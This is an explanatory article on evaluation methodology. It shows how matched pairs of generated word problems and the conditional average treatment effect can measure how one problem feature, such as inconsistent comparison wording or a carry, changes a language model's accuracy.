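# Measuring how a problem feature changes a language model's accuracy with matched pairs of test items

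## Why existing test questions cannot show what a feature does to accuracy

A matched-pair test measures how much one property of a problem changes the accuracy of a language model. An evaluator writes two versions of a problem that differ only in that property, or has a program generate them, runs the model on both, and averages the difference in correctness over many such pairs. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, illustrate one such property with a problem about apples. Both versions begin with "Alice has 5 apples" and end by asking how many apples Bob has. Between the two stands one of these sentences:

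- Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice.
- Alice has 3 more apples than Bob.

Both versions are solved by calculating 5 − 3 = 2. The wording of the first is *consistent* because "fewer" suggests subtraction, the operation the solver needs, whereas the wording of the second is *inconsistent* because "more" suggests addition, which gives the wrong answer. Inconsistent problems are harder for children, and Opedal and colleagues wanted to know whether they are also harder for language models. The *feature* is the property that the evaluator varies, which here is the wording of the comparison.

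### Sorting a benchmark by the feature

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, already contain thousands of word problems. Labeling each problem as consistent or inconsistent and comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups would take less work than writing pairs.

Existing test sets sometimes contain too few relevant problems to compare. Opedal and colleagues found 15 consistent comparison problems and 3 inconsistent ones in three public collections of word problems (MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP). Accuracy on three problems can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

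A larger collection would still leave a worse difficulty, which is that problems with different wording usually differ in other ways as well. Suppose a benchmark holds 400 comparison problems, half of them consistent, and suppose its writers reached for inconsistent wording mostly when they were writing longer problems. One model might then score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Problem length | Consistent: correct answers | Inconsistent: correct answers | Gap |
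|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 144 of 160 (90%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 2.5 points |
| Long | 20 of 40 (50%) | 76 of 160 (47.5%) | 2.5 points |
| All | 164 of 200 (82%) | 111 of 200 (55.5%) | 26.5 points |

Among problems of equal length, inconsistent wording lowers the model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would attribute a drop of 26.5 points to wording. The other 24 points come from length, because four fifths of the inconsistent problems are long, compared with one fifth of the consistent ones, and the model's accuracy is 40 points lower on long problems whatever their wording.

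Length is a *confounder* here. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) defines confounders as variables that influence both which treatment a case receives and its outcome. A strong enough confounder can reverse the direction of a measured difference. If the 35 in the table were 37 and the 76 were 84, the model would do better on inconsistent wording at both lengths, but its accuracy in the bottom row would still be 21.5 points higher on consistent wording. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes as an association that reverses or disappears within the subgroups of a confounding variable.

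Comparing problems of equal length isolates the feature's effect in the table only because length is the only other difference between them. Real problems also differ in the size of their numbers, their vocabulary, the number of people and objects, and the order of the facts. They also differ in whether they appeared in the model's training data, which nobody outside the developer can check for most models.

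### Regressions on item features

Regression extends the equal-length comparison to many properties at once. The analyst lists each question's features and fits a model that predicts accuracy or difficulty from them. The weight on a feature estimates how accuracy changes with that feature when the other listed features are held constant.

Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024), in *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, did something similar with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They asked each of four open models every question five times. For each model, they kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and trained simple classifiers to predict which kind a question was from features of its text and solution. Long questions with many noun phrases tended to be hard, as did questions that need many different operations or outside knowledge, such as the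 number of cents in a dollar. For Mistral-7B, though, the best of these classifiers was right on 81.4% of test questions, only slightly better than the 78.5% it would have scored by guessing "always wrong" for every question.

Srivatsa and Kochmar saw the confounding problem and tried to avoid it by sorting the questions into 100 clusters with nearly the same mathematical features, so that mostly the wording would vary within a cluster. In one cluster of 62 questions, longer questions had lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.42). But they report only five such correlations, which they call notable, from four of the 100 clusters, so it is hard to know what the correlations are in the other 96. They conclude that a fuller analysis would need generated paraphrases. They also give one matched pair, which is very little evidence by itself. The model Llama2-70B got a question about the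 price of macaroni wrong, then got it right once they added a note that $1 is 100 cents.

Other regressions have a different problem, which is overlapping features. In *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) regressed correctness on 51 features across 20,000 problems that they had made by changing the numbers in existing ones. Division and a higher count of operations were associated with failure for most models. Other weights differed between models. Mistral 7B did relatively well when the answer was a small number, and MetaMath 7B did better when it was between 32 and 128. Xie and colleagues suggest that different models have specialized in different ranges, perhaps because of their training data. That may be so, but their features include both the number of operations and the number of nodes in a tree diagram of the solution, and each operation adds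 a node. When two features rise and fall together like this, a regression has little basis for separating their effects, and small chance differences in the data can change the weights.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for a program that classifies the sentiment of news articles. Articles about a controversial politician tend to contain heated adjectives. An analysis of correlations may link the politician's name to negative classifications, but it cannot show whether the name or the adjectives caused them.

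*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* by Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) is the most recent and most ambitious of these studies. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K question from the answers of 5,000 models, had a language model propose explanations in plain English, and kept those that best predicted difficulty. These explanations accounted for 37% of the variation in difficulty among unseen GSM8K questions and 9% on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution. Of the five leading explanations for GSM8K, a wrong reference answer was associated with the largest gap in difficulty. This is useful for checking the benchmark, but it doesn't show which problems are hard for a model to solve. Cui and colleagues tested their causal claim by editing questions rather than relying on the regression.

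An evaluator can use a regression to identify which questions a model will probably fail and which features are worth testing properly. The regression's weight for a feature equals that feature's effect on accuracy only if the regression includes every confounder and its equation has roughly the right shape. The evaluator cannot confirm from the benchmark that every confounder is included.

### Potential outcomes and the average effect

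The evaluator wants to know whether the model would have solved the same problem in the other wording, but the benchmark does not contain that version.

Statisticians describe this in terms of *potential outcomes*. For one model and one problem, Y(x) is the result the model would give in consistent wording, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and Y(x′) is the result it would give in inconsistent wording. Both values are defined for the problem, whichever wording a test uses. The feature corresponds to the *treatment* in a medical trial. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in the textbook chapter *Causality*, introduce the scheme with an aspirin and a headache. The headache may go away only with the aspirin, only without it, in both cases or in neither, just as a model may solve the apples problem only with "fewer", only with "more", with both or with neither. The effect of the wording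 on that one problem is Y(x) − Y(x′), which is 1 if the model solves the problem only in the consistent wording, −1 if it solves it only in the inconsistent wording, and 0 if the wording makes no difference.

The mean of this quantity over a whole population of problems is the *average treatment effect*. Usually an evaluator cares about some narrower group, such as comparison problems that take a single step, and the mean within such a group is the *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE:

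CATE = E[Y(x) − Y(x′) | Z]

Here Y is correctness, x and x′ are the two values of the feature, and Z is the group of items. E stands for expected value and the vertical bar means "given", so each expected value is the mean over the items in Z. A CATE of 0.10 means that the model's accuracy on the group is 10 percentage points higher with consistent wording than with inconsistent wording. The sign depends on which value comes first, and Opedal and colleagues ordered the values so that a positive CATE means the model has more trouble where children have more trouble. The evaluator decides which items belong in Z, and the CATE can change with that decision.

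The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so the CATE is also the accuracy on all of Z in one wording minus the accuracy on all of Z in the other. Sorting a benchmark by wording instead gives the accuracy on the problems that came in consistent wording minus the accuracy on a different set of problems that did not.

In the invented table, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent problems is much larger than the effect of the wording. Suppose someone rewrote the 200 consistent problems in inconsistent wording, and suppose length is the only other thing that affects accuracy. The model would then solve 87.5% of the 160 short problems and 47.5% of the 40 long ones, for a total of 159 problems, or 79.5%. Its accuracy on these problems would fall from 82% to 79.5%, so the effect of the wording is 2.5 points. The model scores 55.5% on the table's original inconsistent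 problems, which is another 24 points lower, and that 24-point difference would remain even if every problem in the benchmark had the same wording.

Randomized experiments deal with this by assigning the treatment to each case at random. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of the potential outcomes, a condition called *ignorability*, so the two groups differ only by chance. Benchmark writers did not assign features to their questions at random, so an analyst who uses those questions has to assume that ignorability holds among questions with the same measured features. As Feder, Keith and colleagues note, the analyst must also assume that every kind of case had some chance of receiving either treatment (*positivity*). Positivity is hard to defend when a whole collection contains only three inconsistent problems.

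### Observing both outcomes

Even with random assignment, experiments on people leave half of the data missing. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic program cannot also have spent that year in the standard one. Short tasks have a similar problem, because a child who has just worked out that Bob has 2 apples carries that answer into the second version of the problem. Imbens and Rubin count the same person at a later time as a different unit. Researchers therefore usually give one treatment to some people and the other treatment to others, and estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each person.

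Holland does allow that the same unit can sometimes be used to compare two treatments. Someone who flicks a light switch, for example, may reasonably believe they know what the room looks like with the light on and with it off. This belief assumes that the response to a treatment does not depend on when the treatment happens (*temporal stability*) and that the earlier treatment does not affect the later response (*causal transience*).

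A language model behaves very much like the light switch. Answering a question does not change its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a new conversation carries nothing over from the previous one. Temporal stability still fails if the provider updates the model between the two runs, and causal transience fails if both versions go into one chat session or the product keeps a memory of past chats. An evaluator who uses the same model, the same settings and an empty conversation each time can observe both outcomes of a pair.

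*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) uses this to measure how politeness changes the length of a model's replies. The researchers made a non-polite version of each polite prompt and a polite version of each non-polite prompt, then sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time. Opedal and colleagues built 500 pairs for each feature they tested and had every model answer both items in each pair.

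Each problem is thus compared with an edited version of itself. Properties that the two versions share, such as the names, the numbers and the number of steps, cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them, even if nobody thought to measure those properties. This is the main advantage over a regression, where an unmeasured property can bias the estimate without anyone noticing. However, the comparison depends heavily on the edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that any change to a text alters its surface along with the intended feature. Even the apples pair swaps the order of the two names when it replaces "fewer" with "more".

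Even an evaluator who sees both outcomes does not know them exactly, because most models choose their words partly at random. In Srivatsa and Kochmar's five runs, Llama2-13B got 188 of the 1,319 test questions right every time and 480 wrong every time. On the other 651, nearly half, its answers were right in some runs and wrong in others, so the result of a single run on one of those questions is partly luck. An evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the same prompt, as Yang and colleagues do, or remove nearly all of it by having the model always choose the likeliest next word, as Opedal and colleagues did. Results from the second method, however, hold only for that way of answering.

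The test items are also a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and separates the model's average score on a question from the randomness of any single answer. Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by that randomness. A thousand runs of the apples pair would show how the model handles Alice and Bob, but not how it handles a comparison problem with other names, larger numbers, and desks instead of apples.

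## Defining the feature, the items and the effect

The expression E[Y(x) − Y(x′) | Z] has a value only once the evaluator defines x, x′, Y and Z. Statisticians call the quantity a study aims to measure its *estimand*. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research in general, urges researchers to define theirs precisely and without reference to any statistical model. With matched pairs, the evaluator should do this before writing any items, because these decisions shape the *generator*, the program that produces the items.

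### The two feature values and the sign

Opedal and colleagues ran three tests, and in each a positive CATE means the model does worse on the kind of problem that children find harder. One test compared consistent with inconsistent wording. Another compared *transfer* problems, in which someone gives or receives things, with comparison problems, which are harder for children. The last compared calculations without a carry with those that have one, such as 22 − 3, where a child has to borrow from the tens.

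*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) defines an effect as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, which is the more common convention in statistics. A positive effect then means that the feature raises accuracy. Here are three of Opedal and colleagues' results under both conventions, all from *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

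| Model and feature | Accuracy without the feature | Accuracy with the feature | Effect if positive means "harder, as for children" | Effect if positive means "the feature raises accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B Chat, inconsistent wording | 67.0% | 28.6% | +38.4 points | −38.4 points |
| Mistral 7B, comparison instead of transfer | 49.8% | 58.8% | −9.0 points | +9.0 points |
| Llama2-13B Chat, carry | 73.8% | 78.6% | −4.8 points | +4.8 points |

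The children's convention suits a study of whether models resemble children, but it requires a measurement of the feature's difficulty for people, which many features lack. The statistical convention works for any feature, provided that the evaluator says which value counts as having it. The choice is obvious for a carry, which is either present or absent, but for wording the evaluator has to name a reference, because "fewer" and "more" are two ways of writing the same comparison. With either convention, printing both accuracies next to the difference lets readers check the sign.

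### What may change along with the feature

Most features cannot be changed without changing something else in the problem. Opedal and colleagues deal with this by dividing a word problem into four levels. From bottom to top, these are the text, the *mental model* (the situation the text describes, meaning who has what and how the quantities are related), the arithmetic expression, and the answer. Their rule is that varying a feature at one level should leave every higher level unchanged and change the lower levels as little as possible.

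Consistent and inconsistent wording differ only in the text, so the situation, the expression and the answer stay the same. Transfer and comparison problems differ in the mental model. If Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob, the number she has left is 5 − 3 = 2, the same expression and answer as in the matching comparison problem, but the text has to change because it describes a different situation. Opedal and colleagues kept the names the same in each sentence and made the rest of the wording as similar as they could. Adding a carry changes the arithmetic expression and therefore the numbers in the text, but the story and the answer stay the same. For example, 458 − 244 and 452 − 238 both equal 214, but only 452 − 238 needs a carry.

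The levels below the feature can still affect the result. As Yang and colleagues point out, any change of situation can be worded in several ways, and if the model responds differently to those wordings, the effect of comparison problems depends on which ones are used. In the transfer test, Opedal and colleagues chose consistent or inconsistent wording for the comparisons at random. Llama2-13B Chat solved 79.4% of the transfer problems and 48.0% of the comparison problems, an effect of 31.4 points. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of those comparison problems were consistent and half inconsistent, and that the accuracy gap between them was 38.4 points, as in the wording test. The model would have solved about 67% of the consistent ones and 29% of the inconsistent ones. The effect of comparison would have been about 12 points with consistent wording only and about 51 with inconsistent wording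 only. An evaluator should therefore record which wordings each feature value includes, and in what proportions.

### Direct and total effects

Changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the correct answer too, and then it is unclear which of the two made the problem harder. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, separate these possibilities with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One of their examples is a problem about Mark, who has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more. The operation is addition, the numbers are 12 and 13, the correct answer is 25, and the names and objects are what they call the surface text. The main routes to the model's prediction are these:

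- operation → correct answer → prediction
- numbers → correct answer → prediction
- numbers → prediction
- surface text → prediction

A model that works out the sum uses the two routes that pass through the correct answer. The other routes are shortcuts. For instance, a model might get 100 + 100 right partly because it has often seen the number 100.

The *total effect* of the numbers is their effect along all routes, and the *direct effect* is their effect when the correct answer stays fixed. Stolfo and colleagues measure the total effect by drawing new numbers freely, and the direct effect by drawing only numbers that give the same answer, such as 9 and 16 in place of 12 and 13. In this graph, changing the surface text does not affect the correct answer, so its direct and total effects are the same.

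Direct and total effects can differ greatly. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect on clots may be small even if its direct effect is harmful.

The evaluator's question determines which of the two effects to measure. Suppose the feature is the size of the numbers. Replacing 12 + 13 with 512 + 613 also raises the answer from 25 to 1,125, and the model may fail only because longer answers are harder to get right. A company that plans to use the model on larger amounts needs the total effect, which includes such failures. A researcher who wants to know whether large numbers cause trouble even when the answer is small could compare 38 − 13 with 1,138 − 1,113, which both equal 25.

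The value at which the answer is fixed can also matter. Pearl distinguishes a *controlled* direct effect, where the researcher picks that value, from a *natural* direct effect, where the value is what it would have been without the treatment. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would not take aspirin without the treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. An evaluator would measure a controlled effect of the carry by setting every answer to 214, and a natural one by writing a problem without a carry and then looking for numbers with a carry that give the same answer. Pearl notes that measuring the natural effect requires testing the same group twice, which an evaluator with matched pairs already does.

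Stolfo and colleagues' graph is an assumption about how the parts of a problem are related, and other kinds of text need other graphs. In the news articles that *CausaLM* discusses, naming a controversial politician influences which adjectives the writer chooses. Replacing the name but keeping the adjectives measures a direct effect of the name, while rewriting the article as a journalist would have written it about the other politician measures something closer to a total effect. Either effect is reasonable to measure, but an evaluator who hasn't chosen between them will probably end up with pairs of both kinds.

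### The item population

A CATE is an average over an *item population*, which is a set of problems and how common each kind is. For a benchmark, Miller has to imagine the larger population the questions came from. A generator makes the population explicit because its code fixes how often each kind of problem appears. For example, Opedal and colleagues' generator makes every number of reasoning steps equally likely, draws the stated numbers from 2 to 20, and redraws them if any intermediate result exceeds 999. Their CATE for wording is an average over such problems with one to five steps.

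The mix matters whenever the effect differs between kinds of problem. Suppose inconsistent wording lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points on one-step problems and by 40 points on five-step problems, with the other lengths in between (the numbers are invented):

| Steps | Effect | Share in an even mix | Contribution | Share in a mostly short mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 20% | 1 | 40% | 2 |
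| 2 | 10 points | 20% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| 3 | 15 points | 20% | 3 | 15% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 20 points | 20% | 4 | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 40 points | 20% | 8 | 5% | 2 |
| All | | 100% | **18 points** | 100% | **11.25 points** |

Each contribution is the effect multiplied by the share, and the CATE is the sum of the contributions. The model and the effect at each length are the same in both mixes, but the CATE falls from 18 to 11.25 points, mostly because the contribution from five-step problems falls from 8 points to 2.

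Both averages are correct for their own population. An even mix is convenient for learning how the effect changes with length, since every length gets the same number of pairs. To predict how much the wording matters for a tutoring website whose exercises are mostly short, the evaluator should take the share of each length from that website. Reporting the effect at each length as well as the average lets other people apply their own shares. But if the generator never makes six-step problems, changing the shares can't produce an estimate for them.

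Another reason to fix the population in advance is that one experiment contains many CATEs. Vegetabile constructs a case with two background variables, X₁ and X₂, in which the average effect is x₁² + 1 among units with X₁ = x₁ and 3 − x₂² among units with X₂ = x₂. When units are grouped by X₁, the effect is always positive and grows as x₁ moves away from zero, but when they are grouped by X₂, it shrinks and eventually turns negative as x₂ moves away from zero. Both descriptions are true of the same data, so an evaluator who tries several groupings after seeing the results can easily find one that supports a favorite conclusion.

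### Correctness as a probability

Treating Y(x) as 1 or 0 works for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A model that chooses its words partly at random might solve an item in 8 runs out of 10, so its outcome is better defined as a probability. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers the item correctly when the feature has the value x. The effect on that item is p(x) − p(x′), which can be any value from −1 to 1, and the CATE is the mean of these differences over the item population.

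*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) defines a similar effect for a step in a model's written reasoning, as the probability of the outcome with the step intact minus the probability with the step altered. The paper calculates this effect separately in two contexts, one with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and one with those steps slightly altered too. The condition in "conditional average" is the surrounding text here, whereas in the wording example it was the number of steps.

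These probabilities depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so every p(x) becomes 0 or 1. Miller warns that this changes the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single word, and its probability of being correct is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1, so its average accuracy is 2/3. At temperature 0 it gets only the questions with a probability above 1/2 right, which raises its accuracy to 3/4.

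Changing the temperature can change effects even more than accuracies. If the feature lowers the probability of a correct answer on a one-word true/false item from 0.95 to 0.85, the effect is 10 points, but at temperature 0 the model is right both times and the effect is zero. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the effect is again 10 points, but at temperature 0 it is 100 points. These distortions may partly cancel over a large population of items, but this isn't guaranteed. The sensible choice is usually the temperature at which people will use the model.

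The definition also has to cover responses that contain no usable answer. Clinical trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking the drug, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, has published guidance that researchers should consider such events when they define the effect. Opedal and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). If one wording made a model reason longer, more of its responses would reach such a limit, and the measured effect would include mistakes caused by the limit. An evaluator who doesn't want to count those mistakes needs a higher limit.

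### The average, the single item and the share of changed answers

A CATE of 10 points is an average, and the feature's effect on individual items can differ widely from it. Vegetabile gives an example in which the average effect is exactly 1 in every group that the researcher can observe, but an unobserved variable makes the individual effects vary so widely that, by his formula, about 36% of them are negative. An evaluator with matched pairs can look at the individual effects, and may find that the feature makes some items much harder and others easier even though the average effect is small.

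The share of answers that change is different from the CATE. Suppose a model at temperature 0 solves 20 of 100 pairs only in consistent wording and another 20 only in inconsistent wording. These 40 are *discordant pairs*, in which the model gets exactly one of the two items right. If a is the share of pairs that the model solves only with x, and b is the share that it solves only with x′, then the CATE is a − b and the share of discordant pairs is a + b. In this example, a and b are both 20%, so the CATE is zero and the share of discordant pairs is 40%.

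Many studies report how often a model's answers change. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. This figure alone does not show the change in accuracy, which could be anything from a 14.9-point fall to a 14.9-point rise. Stolfo and colleagues also count changed predictions. On problems with three numbers, GPT-3 Davinci-003 gave a different prediction 87% of the time when they replaced the numbers but kept the correct answer the same. At least one of two different predictions must be wrong, so the model was unreliable. But when both predictions are wrong and different, the pair adds to this count and not to the CATE.

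Random sampling also inflates the share. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each item in a pair, the feature has no effect on that pair, but the model will still get exactly one item right in 18% of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

### A template for stating the effect

An evaluator can record all of these decisions in one paragraph before building the generator. The example below is for the wording test, and an evaluator running another study would replace the italicized parts.

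The effect is the probability that Mistral 7B Instruct answers an item correctly with consistent wording minus the probability with inconsistent wording, averaged over pairs and expressed in percentage points. A positive value means that inconsistent wording lowers accuracy. Within a pair, the situation, numbers, arithmetic and correct answer stay the same, but the order of the two names in the comparison sentence changes along with the feature. The average covers problems of one to five steps, with each length equally common and stated numbers from 2 to 20. The model answers in a new conversation each time, with chain-of-thought prompting at temperature 0.7. A response without a final number counts as incorrect.

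## Generating pairs that differ in one feature

An evaluator has the most control over how two problems differ when a program writes both. Opedal and colleagues built a generator that picks the structure of a problem, fills in words and numbers, turns the result into sentences, and has a language model correct the grammar. The two problems in a pair share all of these choices except the ones that make up the feature.

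### The parts of a problem

The generator uses a notation called MathWorld, in which every sentence has a *logical form*. A logical form consists of a *predicate*, which is the kind of fact the sentence states, and the details of that fact, such as a person, an object and a quantity. Some also include a unit, such as kilograms, or an attribute, such as red. There are four predicates:

| Predicate | What it states | Example | Calculation |
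|---|---|---|---|
| container | how many things someone has | Alice has 5 apples. | none |
| transfer | that someone gains or loses things | Alice gave Bob 3 apples. | Alice's new amount = her old amount − 3 |
| comparison | how two people's amounts are related | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. | Bob's amount = Alice's amount − 3 |
| rate | how many of one thing go with each of another | Each of Alice's baskets holds 4 apples. | apples = baskets × 4 |

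Comparisons can also be multiplicative, as in "twice as many". Every predicate except container represents an equation with one unknown, so it adds one step to the solution. The logical forms of all the sentences, in order, make up the problem's mental model. Replacing the names, objects and numbers with placeholders leaves the problem's *structure*, which many problems can share.

### From structure to finished pair

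For the test of consistent and inconsistent wording, the procedure is roughly this:

```
steps     = random whole number from 1 to 5
structure = random structure with that many steps
words     = random names and objects from handwritten lists
repeat
    numbers = one random whole number from 2 to 20 per predicate
    results = the result of each step, in order
until every result is a whole number from 0 to 999
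for each wording (consistent, inconsistent)
    text = one template sentence per logical form, plus a question
    text = language model's grammar correction of text
answer = result of the last step
```

Here is an invented problem at each stage, with the logical forms slightly simplified:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Structure | container(agent1, n1, entity1); transfer(agent1 gains n2, entity1); comparison(agent2 has n3 less than agent1, entity1) |
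| 2. Words and numbers | container(Clara, 14, brush); transfer(Clara gains 9, brush); comparison(Hugo has 6 less than Clara, brush) |
| 3. Templates | Clara owns 14 brushs. Clara bought 9 brushs. Hugo has 6 fewer brushs than Clara. How many brushs does Hugo have? |
| 4. Correction | Clara owns 14 brushes. Clara bought 9 brushes. Hugo has 6 fewer brushes than Clara. How many brushes does Hugo have? |

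The structure already determines the calculation, (n1 + n2) − n3, and the question always asks for the result of the last step. Clara has 14 + 9 = 23 brushes, so Hugo has 23 − 6 = 17.

At the second stage, the generator might have drawn 3, 4 and 16 first. Clara would then have 7 brushes and Hugo −9, so the generator would have discarded all three numbers and drawn again. Finding usable numbers takes only about 4 milliseconds on average. Opedal and colleagues left 0 and 1 out of the range to avoid phrases such as "1 times as many".

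Redrawing also changes which numbers appear. In a one-step subtraction problem, both numbers would average 11 if the generator kept every draw. Because it keeps only draws with a result of at least 0, the starting number averages 14 and the number subtracted averages 8. This doesn't bias the comparison within a pair, because both items have the same numbers. But subtraction problems have different numbers from addition problems, so a difference in accuracy between the two types could come partly from the numbers.

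The two items in a pair first differ at the third stage. The logical form of the comparison contains only the two people, the object and the difference between their amounts, so "Hugo has 6 fewer brushes than Clara" and "Clara has 6 more brushes than Hugo" both express it. The generator writes one item with each sentence and keeps the rest of the text the same. People wrote the templates and matched each to a predicate, so the text should have exactly the same meaning as the logical forms.

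The fourth stage corrects mistakes that the templates produce, such as "brushs". Opedal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo fix the grammar and awkward phrases at temperature 0, and told it not to solve the problem or change any numbers or operations. A sentence can lose its intended meaning only at this stage, and the model did sometimes turn inconsistent wording into consistent wording. Opedal and colleagues left GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the models they tested, in case its corrections favored it.

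### Consistent and inconsistent wording

Each problem in the wording test has exactly one comparison, with up to two transfers or rates before it and up to two after it. The comparison introduces the second person, and the question is about that person. Across the test, the comparisons require all four arithmetic operations.

This mix of operations helps to separate the feature from the words that express it. The consistent version of a subtraction problem contains "fewer", but the consistent version of an addition problem contains "more". For example, in an addition problem, "Hugo has 6 more brushes than Clara" is consistent and "Clara has 6 fewer brushes than Hugo" is inconsistent. If a model did worse whenever it read "fewer", it would lose accuracy on consistent subtraction problems and inconsistent addition problems. These losses would roughly cancel if both operations were equally common,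 but in a test with only subtraction problems, the loss would look like an effect of consistency.

The order of the names also changes with the wording, but it does not cancel in this way, because the consistent version puts Hugo first whichever operation the problem needs. An evaluator could add templates with the opposite order, such as "Compared with Clara, Hugo has 6 fewer brushes" and "Compared with Hugo, Clara has 6 more brushes", so that both wordings occur with both orders.

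In this design, the comparison's position also depends on the problem's length. A five-step problem always has its comparison at the third step, while a one-step problem consists only of the comparison. If the effect changes with length, the position of the comparison may be part of the reason.

### Transfer and comparison problems

For the transfer test, the generator writes one container sentence followed by one to five transfers, or the same container sentence followed by one to five comparisons. Here is an invented pair with two steps, with the same names and calculation in both versions:

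- **Transfer:** Priya has 15 marbles. Priya gave 6 marbles to Tom. Lena gave 4 marbles to Priya. How many marbles does Priya have?
- **Comparison:** Priya has 15 marbles. Tom has 6 fewer marbles than Priya. Lena has 4 more marbles than Tom. How many marbles does Lena have?

The answer to both problems is 15 − 6 + 4 = 13. In the transfer problem, the solver only has to track Priya's marbles, and the question is about the person from the first sentence. In the comparison problem, three people have different amounts, and the question is about the last of them. A five-step comparison problem involves six people. A model could therefore do worse on comparison problems because it mixes up who has what, even if it interprets each comparison correctly.

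This difference follows from how Opedal and colleagues define the two types. Every transfer changes the same person's amount, while every comparison introduces a new person. Restricting the test to one-step problems makes the difference smaller, but the comparison problem still involves two people's amounts and the transfer problem needs only one person's. An evaluator should therefore describe the result as the effect of replacing a chain of transfers with a chain of comparisons.

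### Carry and no carry

The carry test uses the simplest structure, one container and one comparison, and changes only the numbers. The two numbers in the problem and the answer all have three digits, because children seem to remember the answers to small sums instead of working them out. The two items in a pair have the same answer, and the item with a carry may have one in the units, the tens or both.

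The usual range of 2 to 20 is too small for this, so the evaluator needs another way to choose numbers. One simple method is to pick an answer and list the pairs of numbers that add up to it. There are 268 ways to write 467 as the sum of two three-digit numbers, counting 342 + 125 and 125 + 342 separately. Of these, 168 need no carry and 100 need at least one. The evaluator could draw 342 + 125 from the 168 and 318 + 149 from the 100, and put each pair of numbers into the same story.

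The names, objects, wording and answer are now the same, but the digits still differ. When two numbers are added, the sum of their digits equals the sum of the answer's digits plus 9 for every carry. For example, 342 + 125 and 318 + 149 both equal 467, whose digits sum to 17. The digits of 342 and 125 also sum to 17, but those of 318 and 149 sum to 26 because that addition has one carry. For a fixed answer, a problem with a carry therefore always has a larger digit sum than one without, so a model that has trouble with 8s and 9s would appear to have trouble with carrying.

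Adding a round number such as 100 or 200 never requires a carry, so these numbers appear only in the items without a carry. They may make those items easier for other reasons. The evaluator can easily avoid this by leaving out every number that contains a zero.

### Control and naturalness

Generated problems like these read like lists of facts, and few people would write them. Other methods start from more natural text but usually allow less control over what changes.

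Stolfo and colleagues took their problems from the same three collections where Opedal and colleagues had found few comparison problems. They removed the numbers, which left 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, and then filled the templates with new numbers up to 300. They also turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the model's next word should be the answer.

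Putting new numbers into an existing word problem gives about as much control over number features as a generator does. In one pair, a school has either 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each or 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each, and the answer is 130 both times. The wording stays natural, but new numbers can make a realistic story strange, as with a school of 65 tiny buildings.

Changing the wording is much harder with this method, because each template exists in only one wording. Stolfo and colleagues instead replaced the whole story with another that needs the same operation. For example, they paired a problem about 6 cases of 17 t-shirts with one about 17 friends who each need 6 roller coaster tickets. The topic, length, vocabulary and order of the numbers all change, so such pairs can show that a model is sensitive to the story in general, but not which property of the story matters.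 The method can't change the operation alone either, since a different operation needs a different text. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that, ideally, people would create the pairs by editing each template as little as possible.

Cui and colleagues used a language model to make these edits. Their method first determines whether a question has a certain property. If it does, the model removes or simplifies the property, and if it doesn't, the model adds it where it can do so naturally. The model also writes a new reference answer. Two other models then solve the edited question from scratch and check the edit, and both must accept the edit.

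The edited problems read like ordinary benchmark questions, but the edits change more than the intended property. One of the properties is that a problem involves four or more distinct things or categories. To add it to a question about the cost of shorts, pants and shoes, the model added 3 shirts at $15 each. This also made the question longer, added another price, another multiplication and another addition, and raised the answer from $243 to $288. An edit that changes other properties along with the intended one is a *compound edit*. A better editor would not have helped much here, because a fourth category could hardly come without a fourth price. The pair is suitable for measuring the effect of one more category and everything that this involves, but not the effect of the number of categories to keep in mind alone.

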